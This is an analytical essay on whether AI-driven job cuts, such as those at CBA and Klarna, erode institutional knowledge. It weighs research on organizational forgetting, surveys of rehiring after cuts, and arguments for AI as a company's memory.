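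Kathryn Sullivan's case comes closest to a loss of knowledge. She was one of the 45 and had worked at the bank for 25 years, according to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*. She spent her last few years there writing scripts for another of the bank's chatbots, Bumblebee, and testing its replies. She expected a new role when that work ended, but the bank made her redundant. Some of what she knew is still in the scripts, but somebody has to notice when a script no longer fits the bank's products. At the bank's next annual meeting, she told executives that some people had been offered different jobs from the ones they had lost. SBS doesn't report any mistakes caused by her leaving.

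UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI job cuts risk weakening business judgement* reports that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, cut about 700 jobs between 2022 and 2024, mostly in customer service, and that its AI assistant handled up to three quarters of customer contacts. By early 2025 customers were less satisfied with Klarna's handling of complex problems. Its chief executive admitted that the company had gone "too far", and it began hiring people again. Lost knowledge may have played a part, since experience should matter most with complex problems, but the assistant might have handled them just as badly if every experienced employee had stayed.

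CBA is still cutting jobs, with 1,000 cuts expected by the end of 2026, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). Since September 2025, Australia's four biggest banks have cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs in total, though they have moved some of the work abroad instead of giving it to AI. One of the four, NAB, is cutting its technology, risk and compliance teams. Cutting those teams may lose more knowledge than cutting a call center, since part of their job is to know why a rule exists.

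### How AI could wear away the expertise it depends on

Jin Gerlach of the University of Passau in Germany and Donald Lange of Arizona State University propose a theory of what happens when a company relies on AI for years. Their paper, *Fading Memories* (2026), appeared in the Academy of Management Review, which publishes theory.

Gerlach and Lange contrast software that follows fixed rules with machine learning. If a bank programs its computers to refuse any loan above five times the applicant's income, the rule will still be there after everyone who wrote it has retired. A machine-learning system instead finds patterns in past data, and it becomes less accurate as conditions change, a problem known as model drift. People then have to repair it, which may involve supplying new training data, checking which variables still matter or judging whether its predictions are wrong. Gerlach and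 Lange argue that repeated rounds of use and repair can speed up the loss of the knowledge these repairs require.

The University of Passau's *The AI knowledge trap* (2026) gives factory quality control as an example of work that AI might take over. Suppose a factory trains a system on an inspector's past decisions about which welds to reject. The system does well, so she moves to other work and slowly loses her ability to spot bad welds. New employees never learn to spot them, because they don't inspect anything. Then the factory changes its steel supplier, some faults look different, and the system catches only 80 of every 100 bad welds.

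To retrain the system, the factory asks its current staff to label photographs of the new welds. The staff learned what a bad weld looks like from the system's decisions, so they find the same 80 bad welds the system found and mark the other 20 as sound. The retrained system matches all their labels, so the factory records 100% accuracy even though one bad weld in five reaches a customer.

The decline could go unnoticed because the factory checks the system against people whose judgment has declined with it. Gerlach warns that employees who uncritically adopt an outdated model's decisions can damage their own knowledge further. But the University of Passau acknowledges that machine learning can also help a company keep experience when people retire. A skilled inspector who still examined some welds herself would notice the new faults and correct the system.

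Gerlach and Lange collected no new data. They combined earlier findings from organizational research and computer science, and their argument seems to depend on these assumptions:

- Conditions change often enough that the system needs repeated repairs.
- The repairs require people who understand the work.
- People lose skills they don't use, and newcomers learn mainly by doing the work.
- The company doesn't make up for this with training or by leaving some of the work to people.
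- Staff trust the system, and nothing else exposes its mistakes quickly.

The second and last assumptions probably fail in some businesses. A lender finds out which borrowers stopped paying even if no one there can still judge a loan application, and it can retrain its system on those results. Newer AI systems may also do more of the repair work themselves. The trap seems more likely where results come late or are hard to trace, such as those of a hospital rule that prevents one serious bleed every few years.

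Two studies offer some support for the assumptions about people. Hannover Messe's *Leveraging AI, Preserving Human Expertise* (2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which learners did better while they had generative AI. When they lost access, those who had used it without safeguards did worse than learners who had never had it. It also describes a Microsoft Research survey of more than 300 knowledge workers, in which people who trusted AI more tended to report less critical thinking. The experiment is the stronger evidence, but learners have less skill to lose than an inspector with 20 years' practice. The survey relies on self-reports, and neither study followed a company through a cycle of use and repair.

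### How fast organizations forget

Organizations lost knowledge when experienced staff left long before they had AI. For example, nurses at the hospital with the painkiller rule might ask everyone about antidepressants because they always have. If the senior pharmacist who knows the reason leaves, the routine and the written rule remain. The staff may not notice what they have lost until somebody proposes dropping the question and nobody can explain why the nurses ask it.

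Argote (1996), in *Organizational learning curves*, reviewed research on whether the benefits of experience lie mostly in workers, in an organization's structure, or in its technology. A company loses more when people leave if those benefits lie mostly in its workers.

In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, a study of American shipyards in the Second World War, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) concluded that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly. They also concluded that a company's total past output, which researchers had long used to measure its experience, greatly overstates how long that knowledge lasts. By that measure, a shipyard that had built 100 ships was just as experienced five years after the last one.

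Small differences in the share of knowledge a company keeps each month add up to a large difference over time. Suppose the company learns nothing new and the share stays fixed. If it keeps 99% each month, it will have 89% left after a year, compared with 54% if it keeps 95%.

The rate of forgetting is in doubt even for the shipyards. Thompson (2007) used original records from the US National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. With these records, he could account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design will slow down even if its workers remember everything, and a researcher who doesn't know about the switch may mistake the slowdown for forgetting.

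Ambulance companies provide clearer evidence about staff who leave. David and Brachet's *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* found that the departure of experienced workers contributed twice as much to forgetting as the fading of skills among those who stayed.

Argote and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that turnover explained the forgetting in the shipyards. This may be because a shipyard keeps much of its knowledge in equipment, layouts and procedures, while ambulance workers take most of theirs with them when they leave. Forgetting also affects quality, not only speed. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a carmaker and found that forgetting affected the gains from them.

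These studies weren't about AI, but the ambulance result is relevant to how a company introduces it. An employer that gives routine work to AI but keeps its experienced staff risks only that their skills will fade. Dismissing them means losing what they know, which was the larger loss in the ambulance companies. That loss should be compared with ordinary turnover, though, since people also retire and change jobs at companies that use no AI.

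### What surveys of refilled jobs can show

Several surveys have asked employers whether they refilled jobs they had cut because of AI. The best known comes from Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire. The firm publishes some of the results on a page where it also promotes its services to employers who need help with AI-related hiring.

Robert Half has described its American result in two incompatible ways. The firm writes in *Navigating the AI era* that three in ten of the employers that eliminated positions after introducing AI have since added them back, but in *The AI hiring paradox* that three in ten of all employers cut positions and then restored them. If 400 of 1,000 employers had made such cuts, 120 would have restored jobs by the first description and 300 by the second.

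The first version is more believable. The corresponding Canadian survey of 1,365 hiring managers used that wording and got a similar result, 34%, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. But the second version has spread, and Fortune's *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026) repeats it.

The Canadian managers who had restored jobs gave these reasons:

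| Reason | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| AI needed more oversight and checking than expected | 38% |
| Business demand increased | 38% |
| The job involved relationships that AI couldn't replicate | 37% |
| Teams didn't adopt the AI tools fully or consistently | 37% |
| The job needed institutional knowledge or context | 36% |
| Productivity gains fell short | 35% |
| Risk or compliance problems arose | 35% |
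| Remaining staff suffered burnout or strain | 33% |

The shares are too close together to show which reason mattered most. They add up to 289%, so the average manager chose about three reasons. Of every 100 managers who had cut jobs, about 34 restored some, and about 12 gave institutional knowledge as a reason for doing so. Lost knowledge is common enough to take seriously, but higher demand, which was CBA's problem, was just as common.

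Careerminds, an outplacement company, found much more rehiring when it surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year, according to HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. Among organizations that had cut jobs because of AI, 32.7% had already refilled between a quarter and a half of them, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. The combined 68.3% is about twice Robert Half's figure. The two companies surveyed different people, and a result that depends this much on who answers isn't a reliable estimate of how often companies reverse their cuts.

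In a separate survey by the software company Orgvue, 39% of business leaders said they had cut jobs because of AI, and 55% of those said it had been the wrong decision. According to TechSpot, the research firm Forrester predicted in late 2025 that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI.

None of these figures measures knowledge. If a company refills a job with someone who doesn't know why the last person did things a certain way, the job still counts as restored in the survey. A company may also lose a great deal of knowledge and never refill the job because nobody realizes what is missing.

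The reasons can be mixed, as they were at Colacurcio's own company, Syndio. In May 2026 it dismissed Jonathan Vidales, a labor economist who had worked there for five years, in a reorganization. It also gave some remaining employees bigger jobs with sales quotas, and several of them resigned. Vidales applied for a new opening and returned in August. Colacurcio concludes that leaders undervalue institutional knowledge, but by her account the company was short of people mainly because it had wrongly assumed the remaining employees would stay.

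UNSW BusinessThink describes a Gartner study of 350 large companies in which 80% had reduced staff as they adopted AI. Companies that made deeper cuts did not get better financial returns. BusinessThink concludes from this that they had given up institutional knowledge for no measurable gain. The study supports the claim about gains much better than the claim about lost knowledge, because poor returns could have many other causes.

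### The case for AI as a company's memory

Companies lose knowledge when people retire, and most have never been good at preventing it. AI might preserve that knowledge better than their current filing systems. Fortune (2025) says that companies without institutional memory repeat old mistakes and change culture with each new leader, and argues that AI lets them use their accumulated experience.

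Brekke and Yu (2026), in *Why your company keeps forgetting what it knows*, give the most detailed version of this argument. They describe a specialist who goes on parental leave for a year. Her team still has all her files, but not her sense of which ones matter for a decision and in what order. Six months later, a colleague puts together a planning document from scattered sources and gets two important dependencies wrong, even though every fact he needed was in the files. An AI system given the team's procedures could have shown him the relevant facts when he needed them.

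Brekke and Yu recommend building such a system for a particular role or unit, not the whole company. It should capture how people do the work in a tested, reusable form rather than in static documents. They also want experts to approve anything new before the system stores it, since a model that learned freely from chat logs could turn half-correct statements into company records, as AI-kept notes can. They offer no data, but the proposal addresses a real problem with company archives, where people don't know what to look for.

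Some companies have begun to record what their staff know. Fortune (2026) reports that Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, marked its 110th year by interviewing executives and building a digital archive. The magazine expects archives like this to supply AI tools with a company's real history. Brooks (2026), who runs AI at Ford's lending business, argues that generative AI makes it easier to capture knowledge that only a few experts hold. An employee who would never write a 40-page manual might well answer questions for an hour, and a model could then organize the answers.

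The best measured evidence for this side comes from customer support, the kind of work CBA tried to automate. UNSW BusinessThink reports that researchers at MIT and Stanford found a 14% rise in productivity among support workers who used an AI tool, with the largest gains among the less experienced. One would expect newcomers to gain the most if the tool gave them some of what experienced colleagues already knew. If so, AI can spread knowledge through a company faster than years of working alongside a good colleague.

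But the workers were using AI to help them do their jobs, while CBA wanted a bot to take over part of the job. Higher productivity also doesn't show that newcomers could handle an unfamiliar problem after the experts had gone, because a tool that has learned from good answers to past questions still needs somebody to give the first good answer to a new one.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An AI system can preserve more of what experienced staff know when that knowledge is written down. If the old minutes contain the reason for the hospital's painkiller rule, a system that searches them can find it in seconds, and the hospital loses little when the pharmacist who remembered it retires.

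Other knowledge is unwritten only because nobody asked about it. Lynn Gribble, who studies management at UNSW Business School, gives the example of a lender whose staff check three extra things before they turn down a loan. These checks might change the number of people who get loans by 5%, yet nobody has passed on the reason for them. A human or AI interviewer could probably recover that reason while the staff are still there. Gribble worries that companies bring in AI without doing this first, so the system has the written procedures and recorded exceptions but not the understanding behind them.

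Tacit skill, which people can use but can't fully explain, is the hardest kind of knowledge to save. The weld inspector may know that a weld is bad before she can say why. Interviews won't capture all of that, but a machine-learning system has an advantage over a manual because it can learn some of it from thousands of her decisions, without her explaining them. Gerlach and Lange's theory also applies here, since the system has learned how she judged the old steel, while she would have adapted to the new steel.

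Managers' practical judgment may be even harder to copy. Researchers led by the University of Bath argue that managers develop this judgment through first-hand experience and reflection, and that relying too much on generative AI may weaken it.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas suggest that AI can replace formal, written knowledge but not the tacit knowledge that comes from experience. It would therefore compete with beginners, who have studied a subject but not practiced it, and make experienced workers more valuable. If they are right, a company that keeps AI and beginners but dismisses its experienced staff is making a mistake, because it loses the knowledge that AI can't replace.

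Firms that keep their experts but hire fewer beginners also lose expertise, only more slowly. Robert Half reports that 35% of hiring managers put more emphasis on experienced workers than on entry-level ones, and that AI is taking over data entry, basic analysis and simple customer questions, the tasks on which beginners used to learn. Robert Half is a staffing firm and benefits from more hiring, but the concern is reasonable. The weld inspector presumably began by looking at many ordinary welds. If the factory wants another inspector like her, it will have to let a beginner do work that the AI system could do more cheaply, and pay the inspector to check it.
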